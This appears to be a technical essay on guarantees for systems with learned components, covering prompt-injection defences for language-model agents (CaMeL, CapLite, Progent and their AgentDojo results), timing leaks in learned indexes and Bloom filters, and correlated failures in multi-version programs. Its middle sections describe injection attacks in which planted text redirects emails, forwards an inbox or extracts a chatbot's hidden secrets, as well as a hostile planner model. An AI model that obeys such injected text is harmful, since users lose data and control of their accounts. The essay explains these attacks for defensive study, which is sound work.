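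The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large language or vision models. It distinguishes a model's capability from its authority, so a powerful model can choose actions but carry them out only while the safety conditions hold. The agenda places certifiable autonomous systems of this kind in a later stage of research, after researchers have learned how to combine evidence about separate parts into a claim about the whole system.

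Engineers often have to set the switch's thresholds by testing. For example, a drone might change to its backup when the main model's estimate of its own uncertainty exceeds a tested value. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is useful evidence but not a formal guarantee. If the main model were replaced with a hostile one, the new model could also prevent the switch from ever acting by always outputting low uncertainty. The braking rule avoids this problem because it uses only the car's speed and its distance from the wall.

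## Can a language model agent be secure if the model itself can be fooled?

Nobody has a formula like the braking rule for an assistant that reads a person's email, looks up files and sends replies. Such an assistant is an agent built on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. The model reads a request and outputs tool calls, which are commands such as "send this file to this address", and ordinary code carries them out. Some of these commands are hard to undo, since nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it.

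Attackers can cause wrong tool calls through prompt injection, which means putting instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. The model may obey these instructions as if they came from the user. If a user asks for a summary of the day's email, one of the messages might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) attributes the weakness to programs joining the user's request and the untrusted text into one stream. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another.

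Databases once had a similar weakness because programs pasted users' text into database commands. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers solved this by setting the structure of each command before adding any data. This works because a database language has a strict grammar that separates commands from data. English has no such grammar, so designers have to enforce the separation outside the model.

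### Defences that rely on the model

Many developers have tried to make the model itself resist attacks, for example by adding stern warnings to its instructions. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues measured how long such defences last. They built a chatbot whose hidden instructions contained three secrets, including an access token. An attacking program, which also used a language model, tried to extract the secrets over up to 500 rounds. It sent ten attacks per round, kept the most successful ones and rewrote them in light of the replies. A scoring program gave 0.3 for each secret that appeared in a reply and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or copied instructions.

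After 25 rounds, no single defence had leaked all three secrets, but this changed in the longer runs. The table shows when each defence first reached a score of 0.9, which means that all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | Round of failure |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's text with fixed patterns and a second model | 39 |
| Security rules in the hidden instructions | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
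| Ranking the hidden instructions above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions | 277 |
| Blocking any reply that contains hidden text | none in 500 rounds |

Deep and colleagues conclude that ordinary code has to enforce security boundaries, because the model under attack cannot also enforce them. They report no leaks through the output filter in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would add up to 30,000.

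The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter searches replies for exact pieces of the hidden text and the scoring program counts almost the same thing. A model that spelled a secret backwards would get past both. The attacks also came from the chatbot's own user rather than from a planted email, and most of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing. The failures in the rest of the table do not depend on any of this, and other work provides stronger evidence for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports attacks that bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

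The first row of the table shows that ordinary code can fail too. Part of that defence was a list of fixed patterns, which persuasion cannot change, but the defence was still the first to fail. Its designer had to anticipate every way of asking for a secret, whereas the output filter only needed a list of the secrets. All the defences except the output filter worked better together than any of them did alone, with 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks and a highest score of 0.1, too low to include a secret. This protection is useful, but the leak rate is a measurement rather than a guarantee, and an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in which injections into coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

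### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets a stricter goal. Once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, pursues this goal by using one language model to write a plan without seeing any untrusted text. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, then carries out the plan line by line. A second language model reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools.

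Suppose a user writes, "Send sales-report.pdf to Maria. Her address is in the meeting notes." An attacker who can edit the notes has added a line that gives the attacker's own address as Maria's new one.

1. The planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts Maria's address, fetches the report and emails it to that address.
2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels their contents untrusted.
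3. The reading model receives the notes and has to return an email address. The false line fools it, and it returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter labels this address untrusted as well, because it came from the notes.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a rule that someone has written for the email tool. The rule allows the message if the user has approved the recipient in advance. The attacker's address is not on the approved list, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

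Fixing the plan in advance would not have been enough, because the user wanted every step and only the address was wrong. Willison had proposed the arrangement of two models in 2023, and CaMeL added the labels and rules to address this gap. The labels also record who may read each piece of data, so a rule can stop the agent from emailing a confidential file to someone who should not see it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a theorem that, in designs of this type, changing data labelled untrusted cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. The address extracted from the notes keeps its untrusted label however the attacker words the false line, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

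### How CapLite's mediator checks a call

CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a simpler design for small models. The model proposes a list of tool calls, and a mediator, which is ordinary code, compares each call with values fixed beforehand. The request to send Maria the report would go as follows.

1. Code sorts the tools into those that only read and those that change something, using verbs such as "get" and "send" in their names and descriptions. It also marks the arguments that decide whom or what a change affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file.
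2. Code collects the values that the user stated, which here include "sales-report.pdf" and "Maria" but no email address.
3. The planning model, which sees only the request and the tool descriptions, commits to one email with the report attached and leaves the address to be looked up.
4. The model reads the notes, including the attacker's line. At this stage it can make only reading calls, so it cannot add a second email.
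5. Code looks in the notes for an address that the user also stated. It finds none, so the agent asks the user to confirm one.

If the request had included maria@example.com, the mediator would have found an exact match and allowed the email. The attacker's address would not have matched.

| Situation | No defence | CaMeL with a list of approved contacts | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states Maria's address | sends | sends | sends |
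| Only the notes contain it, and they are correct | sends | sends if Maria is on the list | asks |
| The attacker has changed the notes | may send to the attacker | asks | asks |

Xu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee write integrity. Injected text cannot add a change that the planner did not commit to, and no change can affect a recipient, amount, object or destination that the user neither stated nor confirmed. The mediator also checks the web addresses that the agent opens, because an address can carry private data to an attacker.

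### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. Experimenters hide an attacker's instructions in the data and record whether the agent follows them and whether it still completes the user's task. Xu and colleagues ran six systems on 15 freely available, mostly small models, with 929 attacks on each model.

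| System | What the model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | tool calls only | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% |
| Progent | rules on permitted calls | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | a graph of planned calls | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | an expected sequence of calls, with limits | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% |
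| CaMeL | a program, checked against rules written by people | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| CapLite | a list of calls, checked against the request | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% |

CapLite's zero is expected from its construction, so the last two columns are more informative. Without attacks, the CapLite agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended one. It still made at least one change in 24% of the attacked runs, so its safety did not come from doing nothing. Planning was the most common cause of failure. In 43% of the failed tasks without attacks, the small model left out a needed change or committed to the wrong one.

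The researchers then removed the mediator and repeated the test on eight of the models. Of 7,432 attacks, 1,258 succeeded against the undefended agent, 106 succeeded against the design without the mediator, and none succeeded against the full design. The rest of the design reduced the number of successful attacks by more than 90%, but some still succeeded on every model. Removing the mediator also raised the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack from 25.6% to 31.2%, because the agent could use addresses and other values it found in the data.

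Another variant kept the mediator but let the planner add changes after reading the data, and 53 attacks got through. If an injected command names a recipient the user mentioned, comparing the command with the request does not reveal the attack. The design therefore needs both the early commitment and the final check.

Stronger models lose less performance when CaMeL is added. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, against 84% without the defence, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also processed almost three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run because model providers charge by the amount of text. The loss in performance varies a good deal between models. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and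 no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL's rules blocked at least 17 of the others.

Attackers who adapt do not seem to change this much. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections after seeing which ones worked. This raised the attack success rate against one purpose-built detector from 0% to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues point out that rephrasing an injection cannot help against a system that tracks where data came from, provided that the system's rules are right.

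The loss of usefulness is greatest when nobody can plan the task in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent must read something before it can know what to do next, whereas only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this. On the AgentDyn tasks, CaMeL let no attack succeed but completed none of them, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. The experimenters told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so the test measures what CaMeL can do without a person's help.

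These open-ended requests, where a plan fixed in advance helps least, are also the most vulnerable to injection when the agent has no defense. In tests by Ma and colleagues, injections against an unprotected GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let the data determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For more specific requests, the rate was 64% or lower.

### Who writes the rules

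Somebody has to decide which recipients are approved and which tools can do harm. In CaMeL, people do this by writing and maintaining a short piece of code for each tool. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage such rules and hopes for good default settings instead.

CapLite avoids the work by deriving its rules from the tools' own descriptions. Its developers compared these rules with separate labels for AgentDojo's 74 tools and found every tool in the right class. However, the rules were looser than the labels for 17 of the 79 arguments of tools that make changes. Most of the 17 were dates and times, so an injection could move a reservation or a payment to another day. The method also depends on the descriptions being honest, so a tool called "get_invoice" that secretly made payments could be classed as harmless.

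The third option is to let a model write the rules for each request, which adapts them to the task and saves people from writing them. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this option accounted for most of the successful attacks. With Progent, rules written by the agent's own model let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. The rules were also too strict, blocking between 25% and 77% of the changes the agent attempted under attack. Larger models did no better. Within one family of models, Progent's attack rate rose from 3.0% to 14.2% as model size increased, because the larger models followed injected instructions more readily and the rules they wrote did not make up for it.

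Other tests of Progent had better results. Its developers, who used stronger models, reported that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tried to fool the model that updates Progent's rules by presenting the harmful action as a routine step. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard injection and 25.8% with no defence. But they tested only one small model, and they suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. All of these figures are measured rates, like those of any classifier. Even code that enforces a rule exactly gives no worst-case bound if an attacker can influence what the rule permits.

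CaMeL and CapLite also pass the replace-the-model test only partly. An attacker who replaced CaMeL's reading model would gain little, since the design already assumes that injected text can control that model's output. Replacing the planning model is more serious. In CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, any value written in the plan counts as trusted, so a hostile planner could write in the attacker's address. CapLite's mediator would reject that address because it is not in the request, but it would let a hostile planner delete sales-report.pdf instead of sending it, because the user named that file. Both designs protect against a model that untrusted text has fooled, but they rely on the planner to choose the right kind of action.

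### Harm within the rules

A rule can only limit the actions it describes. Suppose the false line in the meeting notes gives the address of another approved contact, such as a former colleague who now works for a competitor. A rule that checks only the list of contacts would allow the email. The attacker could also exploit a vaguer request, such as "Send Maria the file she asked for in the meeting", by changing the file name in the notes. Maria would then receive the wrong document unless another rule limited who may read it. CapLite would ask in both cases, because the user stated neither the address nor the file name. But it does not check the text of a message, so an injection could put a false sales figure in the email to Maria.

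The agent's answers to its own user have the same weakness. If someone asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a planted review can make the summary false without any forbidden tool call. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this kind of harm. In one AgentDojo attack, the injection only asks the agent to include a particular sentence in its answer, and Xu and colleagues show CapLite repeating that sentence. Xu and colleagues left the 20 cases of this attack out of the success rate for each model because write integrity does not cover them. CaMeL did not repeat the sentence in their example because its planning model never read the review.

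CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker can also learn something about private data from whether a later step runs or fails, even if the rules don't allow the data itself to leave.

### When there is no backup for the task

If a learned Bloom filter's classifier is useless, the filter can still fall back on a structure that answers the same queries. An agent has no such substitute, because no program without a trained model can read a set of meeting notes and work out what someone asked for. Its backup structure can therefore check the model's work but cannot replace it, and when a check fails, the agent usually either refuses or asks the user. The theorem about untrusted data guarantees only a limit on what an attacker can influence, so the agent may still fail to complete the task.

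In this respect an agent is closer to the car, whose backup can stop but cannot drive to the destination. Unlike the car's brakes, though, the agent's backup relies on a person to answer requests for confirmation. Nobody in the experiment answered these requests, and they accounted for 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures on tasks without attacks. In one of these tasks, the agent finished after a single question when a simulated user gave the right answer. Real users are less reliable. Willison describes how people who are constantly asked for approval start to say yes to everything, and a user who approves the attacker's address undoes the check's protection.

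Refusing is not always safe either. Nikolaou and colleagues consider an agent that helps a company's security team and should disconnect a computer once an intruder has taken it over. If an injection persuades the agent to do nothing, the agent breaks no rule about permitted calls. Their extension examines the whole plan before any of it runs, so it can also enforce requirements such as "disconnect the computer at some point" or "get approval first". It rejected all seven faulty plans they wrote to test it, while a simplified version of CaMeL's rules caught only one. The test favoured the extension, since they chose faults that rules about single calls cannot express. But rejecting a bad plan leaves the intruder connected until the model writes a better plan or a person steps in.

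## How can a guarantee fail although the backup works?

Every worst-case bound limits one kind of event under stated assumptions. The backup can therefore behave exactly as proved while an attacker reads other people's data or overloads the service until it is unusable.

### What correct answers reveal

In the always-bet game the attacker chooses the stored set, so passing the game does not show that a filter keeps its set secret. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% accepts every member and one non-member in a hundred. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that the item is a member by 100. A secret key does not change this, because anyone allowed to query the filter gets the same answers. If the email provider's approved addresses belonged to a law firm's clients, a stranger could get evidence that someone is a client by checking whether the filter accepts their address.

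An attacker can also recover the owner's data by timing a learned filter, as Farwah, Singh and Tan show in *Exploiting Time Channel Vulnerability of Learned Bloom Filters* (2024). In the standard design, response times differ because only low-scoring items are checked against the backup filter. A routed filter does one lookup for every item, but its two backups may take slightly different times because they may use different numbers of hash functions.

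Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learned Systems Security*, found a leak in the PGM-index, which has proven limits on the work it does. They filled the index with other people's keys and 100 keys belonging to an attacker, who could look up only those 100. The other people's keys formed either one broad cluster or 50 narrow ones, with the same total number of keys. With a maximum error of 128, the index needed three levels of line segments for the broad cluster and two for the narrow ones, so the attacker's own lookups took a different amount of time in each case.

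| Index | One broad cluster | 50 narrow clusters |
|---|---|---|
| PGM-index | 271 nanoseconds | 219 nanoseconds |
| B-tree | 185 nanoseconds | 186 nanoseconds |

For these measurements, Schuster and colleagues rebuilt the index between lookups to remove the effects of the processor's cache. Without that step, lookup times differed by about 13% even for the B-tree, and by 27% for the PGM-index. The proved limit on the work per lookup held in every run, but the attacker learns from differences below that limit.

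The experiment only distinguished two patterns the researchers had chosen in advance and did not recover any keys. A gap of 52 nanoseconds would also be hard to detect over a busy network without a great many repetitions.

Bao, a learned query optimiser that Microsoft has used in production, can leak individual events. A query optimiser is the part of a database that chooses how to carry out each query. Every plan Bao can choose gives the right answer, so a bad choice only makes the query slower. But Bao retrains its model on recent queries, and a query in the latest batch may get a different plan than it would if it were not in the batch. An attacker can recognise the plan from its running time.

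Schuster and colleagues tested this with 167 complex queries, training the model 50 times with each query in the batch and 50 times without it. For a quarter of the queries, when one particular plan appeared, somebody had recently run the query more than nine times in ten. But that plan appeared in only about a quarter of the cases where the query was in the batch. They picked the most revealing plan for each query after seeing the results, which makes the attack look somewhat better than it would be in use.

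An operator can stop timing attacks by making every response take as long as the slowest one. As Schuster and colleagues point out, this cancels the benefit of a model whose purpose is speed. A learned Bloom filter loses less, because its main purpose is to save memory. The operator can also give each customer a separate index, so that one customer's keys cannot affect another's lookups.

Removing the learned model does not by itself make a filter secure. In *Prefix Siphoning*, Kaufman, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023) attacked databases that use range filters, which check whether a given range might contain a key. These filters had no learned component, but the researchers still identified the beginnings of stored keys, and sometimes whole keys, by timing queries for keys that were not stored.

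### Hiding members among decoys

Equal response times do not limit what the answers themselves reveal. *A Privacy Model for Classical & Learned Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) addresses this with differential privacy. A method is differentially private if adding or removing any one item changes the probability of every possible result by at most a chosen factor, here called R. In this model, the attacker may have unlimited computing power and see inside the filter.

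Tirmazi proposes two ways to alter the set before building the filter. One keeps every member and adds each non-member as a decoy with probability 1/R. The other adds each non-member with probability 1/(1 + R) and drops each member with the same probability, so the filter can wrongly report that a member is absent.

The paper's first version claimed full differential privacy for both methods. But if a filter never denies a member, the probability of a no for a member is 0. Full differential privacy would then limit the probability of a no for a non-member to R × 0 = 0, so the filter would have to accept everything. A revised version therefore claims only one-sided protection for the method that keeps every member. A yes leaves some doubt about whether the person is on the list, but a no proves that they are not. This is often acceptable because being on a list of patients is usually more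 sensitive than being absent from it.

Tirmazi's example is a group of 50 people under a repressive government, ten of whom have volunteered as contacts for minorities. With R at about 20, the filter gains two decoys on average. Someone who sees the filter accept a name can then be about 83% sure that the person is a volunteer (ten out of twelve), up from 20% before, which leaves the volunteers little deniability. With R = 2, there would be 20 decoys and the probability would be 33%.

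Decoys also weaken the limit on false positives. Tirmazi leaves them out of the false positive rate, but a spammer can use a decoy address as easily as any other address that the filter accepts. Suppose there are a billion plausible email addresses and the provider wants decoys to make up at most 1% of the unapproved ones. R must then be at least 100, and the filter holds ten million decoys in addition to its million members. The filter grows from 1.2 to about 13 megabytes and accepts about 2% of unapproved addresses instead of 1%.

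The same protection applies to a learned filter, because the developer alters the set before training the model. The training data must come only from the altered set, since logs of real members' activity could reintroduce the leak. Random decoys also have no pattern for a classifier to recognise, so most would end up in the backup for low-scoring items, and the model would save little space.

### Two programs with the same mistake

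Some older safety systems used a second program as a check on the first. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the system turned the lights red whenever their results differed. A red light is a sound backup, but the system doesn't switch to it if both programs make the same mistake.

The argument for such designs is that if two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To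 enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the table, the first expected figure comes from Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), and the others follow from the published failure rates.

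| Event | Expected in a million tests | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more programs fail | 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more programs fail | 0.5 | 704 |
| Programs 8 and 20 both fail | 0.3 | 323 |

The total of 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20, written at the other university, failed every time program 8 did.

Knight and Leveson traced many of these failures to similar errors of reasoning. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for only one of the two angles that indicate it. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The specification probably didn't cause them, since the researchers had already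 corrected it after an earlier experiment.

A small shared fault is enough to undo the multiplication. Let c be the share of inputs that make every program fail for the same reason, and let q be the chance that a program fails for its own reasons on any other input. For N programs:

probability that all fail = c + (1 − c) q^N

Suppose each program still fails on about one input in 1,000, but one input in 10,000 triggers a fault they all share, so c = 0.0001 and q = 0.0009.

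| Number of programs | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third program hardly helps, because it cannot reduce c. Testing each program separately would not reveal the shared fault, because each program's failure rate is the same with or without it.

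Knight and Leveson studied one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

A replication with AI-written programs found the same pattern in June 2026. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs from the 1986 specification, a third of them in each of three programming languages. They excluded the 21 that failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compares the numbers of joint failures with those expected under independence:

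| Language | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

The observed totals are so close that the same inputs probably caused problems in all three languages, although the totals alone cannot prove it. A developer who asks a second AI model to write a check for the first model's program should therefore not multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

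Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is very high, experiments cannot show that two programs fail independently, so more testing cannot justify multiplying their failure probabilities. To check that the programs fail together no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run the pair for billions of hours, which is the kind of test that multiplying was meant to avoid.

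### Why the filter proof survives shared failures

The proof for a routed filter does not multiply the model's error rate by a backup's. It requires only that the backup's limit hold after every output the model could give. If the chance of a false positive is at most ε after each output o, then:

false positive rate = Σ P(o) · P(backup errs | o) ≤ ε

The sum is a weighted average of numbers that are all at most ε, so it cannot exceed ε. This limit holds even if the model is wrong on exactly the items an attacker sends, or wrong every time. Two programs that check each other have no such limit, because their design does not stop one from failing whenever the other does.

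The proof cannot count any reduction in errors that comes from the model. Suppose a sandwiched filter has a front filter with a 1% false positive rate, and the model and inner backup together wrongly accept 1% of what reaches them. On ordinary queries, the whole filter may accept only 0.01% of non-members. But an attacker who chooses items that the model scores highly gets 1% of them accepted. If the designer promises 0.01%, the guarantee depends on the learned component again.

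The limit after each output depends on the backup's random choices, so it holds only while the model's outputs carry no information about them. The proof also covers only the backup's design, not programming errors in its code. Writing the backup twice protects against such errors less than it seems to. Knight and Leveson suggest that software engineers follow hardware designers in searching for common causes of failure and changing their designs to remove them. Keeping the backup small enough for people to verify its code also helps, as in Sha's example of a slow sorting program that has been proved correct.

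### Holding a system at its worst case

An attacker who cannot push a system past its worst-case bound may still be able to keep it at that bound. Suppose a LevelDB or RocksDB database has 20 batches of records on disk, each with its own filter, and users look up 10,000 absent keys a second. With a 1% false positive rate, the filters let through 2,000 useless reads a second. If an attacker made every filter accept every key, there would be 200,000 useless reads a second. A database whose disks can handle only 50,000 reads a second would still give correct answers, but too slowly to be usable.

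An attacker can fill a filter by inserting keys whose positions do not overlap. A database that sizes each filter for the number of keys it holds limits this attack. With ten bits and seven hash functions per key, chosen keys can set at most 70% of the bits, so the false positive rate cannot exceed 0.7⁷, or about 8%. That is ten times the usual rate, but the disks in the example can handle the resulting 16,000 or so useless reads a second. To fill the array completely, the attacker would have to insert about 43% more keys than the filter was sized for.

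Tirmazi adds a keyed permutation to both databases, so attackers can no longer tell which keys overlap. Filling a filter that has m bits and k hash functions then takes about m ln m / k insertions instead of m/k, which is about eight times as many for a 4-kilobit filter. Each filter still needs a limit on its number of keys, because the permutation only slows the attack.

Operators can plan for a worst case only if it is finite. In ALEX, the learned index without a proved limit on its work, certain insertions make memory use grow exponentially. Schuster and colleagues used such insertions to crash ALEX in 14 seconds on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and within about 15 minutes on one with 512 gigabytes. The same number of ordinary insertions needed little more than 10 gigabytes. A poisoned PGM-index also grows, but only to a size that the operator can plan for.

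Blocking suspicious users is a weaker fix than buying capacity. Schuster and colleagues note that an attacker can insert keys more slowly, mix them with normal requests, or open another account. Limiting each user's requests still helps because it reduces the load the operator has to plan for.

The need for spare capacity makes a learned component less valuable. Schuster and colleagues point out that an attacker who repeats one query often enough can remove all the benefit of Bao's model. This attack could overload a company's servers if it bought fewer of them because the model made queries faster. With enough servers to run the database without the model, the company can still use the model to shorten waiting times and save electricity on ordinary days, but not to reduce the number of servers it needs.

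The scarce resource can be travel time or a person's attention as well as machine capacity. A hostile network can keep a car braking forever, and planted text can make an agent ask for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests. Someone has to plan for the lost journey or the extra staff, just as the database's operator plans for disk reads.

### The wrong property and the exposed key

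A proof can also be correct about a property that does not prevent the harm. For example, CapLite's rules on tool calls do not stop a planted hotel review from making a summary false. Such gaps are easy to miss because the missing property often has a similar name to the proven one. For a Bloom filter, "secure against an adaptive attacker" can mean several different things.

The revised version of Tirmazi's privacy paper shows that a filter can satisfy one of those meanings without satisfying another. A filter that stores its secret key in its own memory can pass both the always-bet and bet-or-pass games, but it fails at once in the model by Filić and colleagues, where the attacker can read that memory. Tirmazi also leaves open how to extend the games to repeated queries and changing sets, which are both routine in a working database.

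Databases make backup copies and send copies to other machines. If the key is in the same file as the filter, every copy contains both. Someone who obtains a copy can search for false positives privately. The operator would see no warning, because the filter's error rate on ordinary queries stays the same.

The fix is to store the key apart from the filter, give as few programs as possible access to it, and be ready to replace it. Replacing the key requires rebuilding the filter from the full list of members, so a provider that has deleted the list cannot recover from a stolen key.

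### A designer's checklist

A designer can check for these weaknesses before deploying a system. The right-hand column applies each check to the email provider's routed filter, whose backups have false positive rates of 5% and 0.5%.

| Check | The email provider's filter |
|---|---|
| Name each harm, then find the property that prevents it. | Spam calls for a limit on false positives. The absence of false negatives protects only approved senders. |
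| Replace the model with a hostile one and go through the proof again. | The limit is 5%, provided that the developer sizes the backups after the model has divided the addresses. Otherwise the model can overload one of them. |
| List what an attacker can do that the proof leaves out. | A spammer can reuse an address that got through, so the provider has to block abused addresses separately. |
| Look for failure rates that someone has multiplied. | The 5% limit involves no multiplication. If the provider adds a spam classifier that misses 1% of spam, it cannot promise 0.05%. |
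| Find every copy of every secret, and practise replacing it. | There are two keys. The provider needs the full list of addresses to rebuild the filters with new ones. |
| Work out what an outsider learns from answers and response times. | Anyone who can test addresses can find out who is probably on the list. The provider can limit the number of tests or add decoys. |
| Calculate the load if every request takes the most expensive path. | Of a million messages from new high-scoring addresses, about 50,000 get through. Whatever checks mail next must be able to handle them. |
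| Compare the running program with the proof's assumptions. | The model must give each address the same score as when the developer built the filter, on every machine that uses it. |
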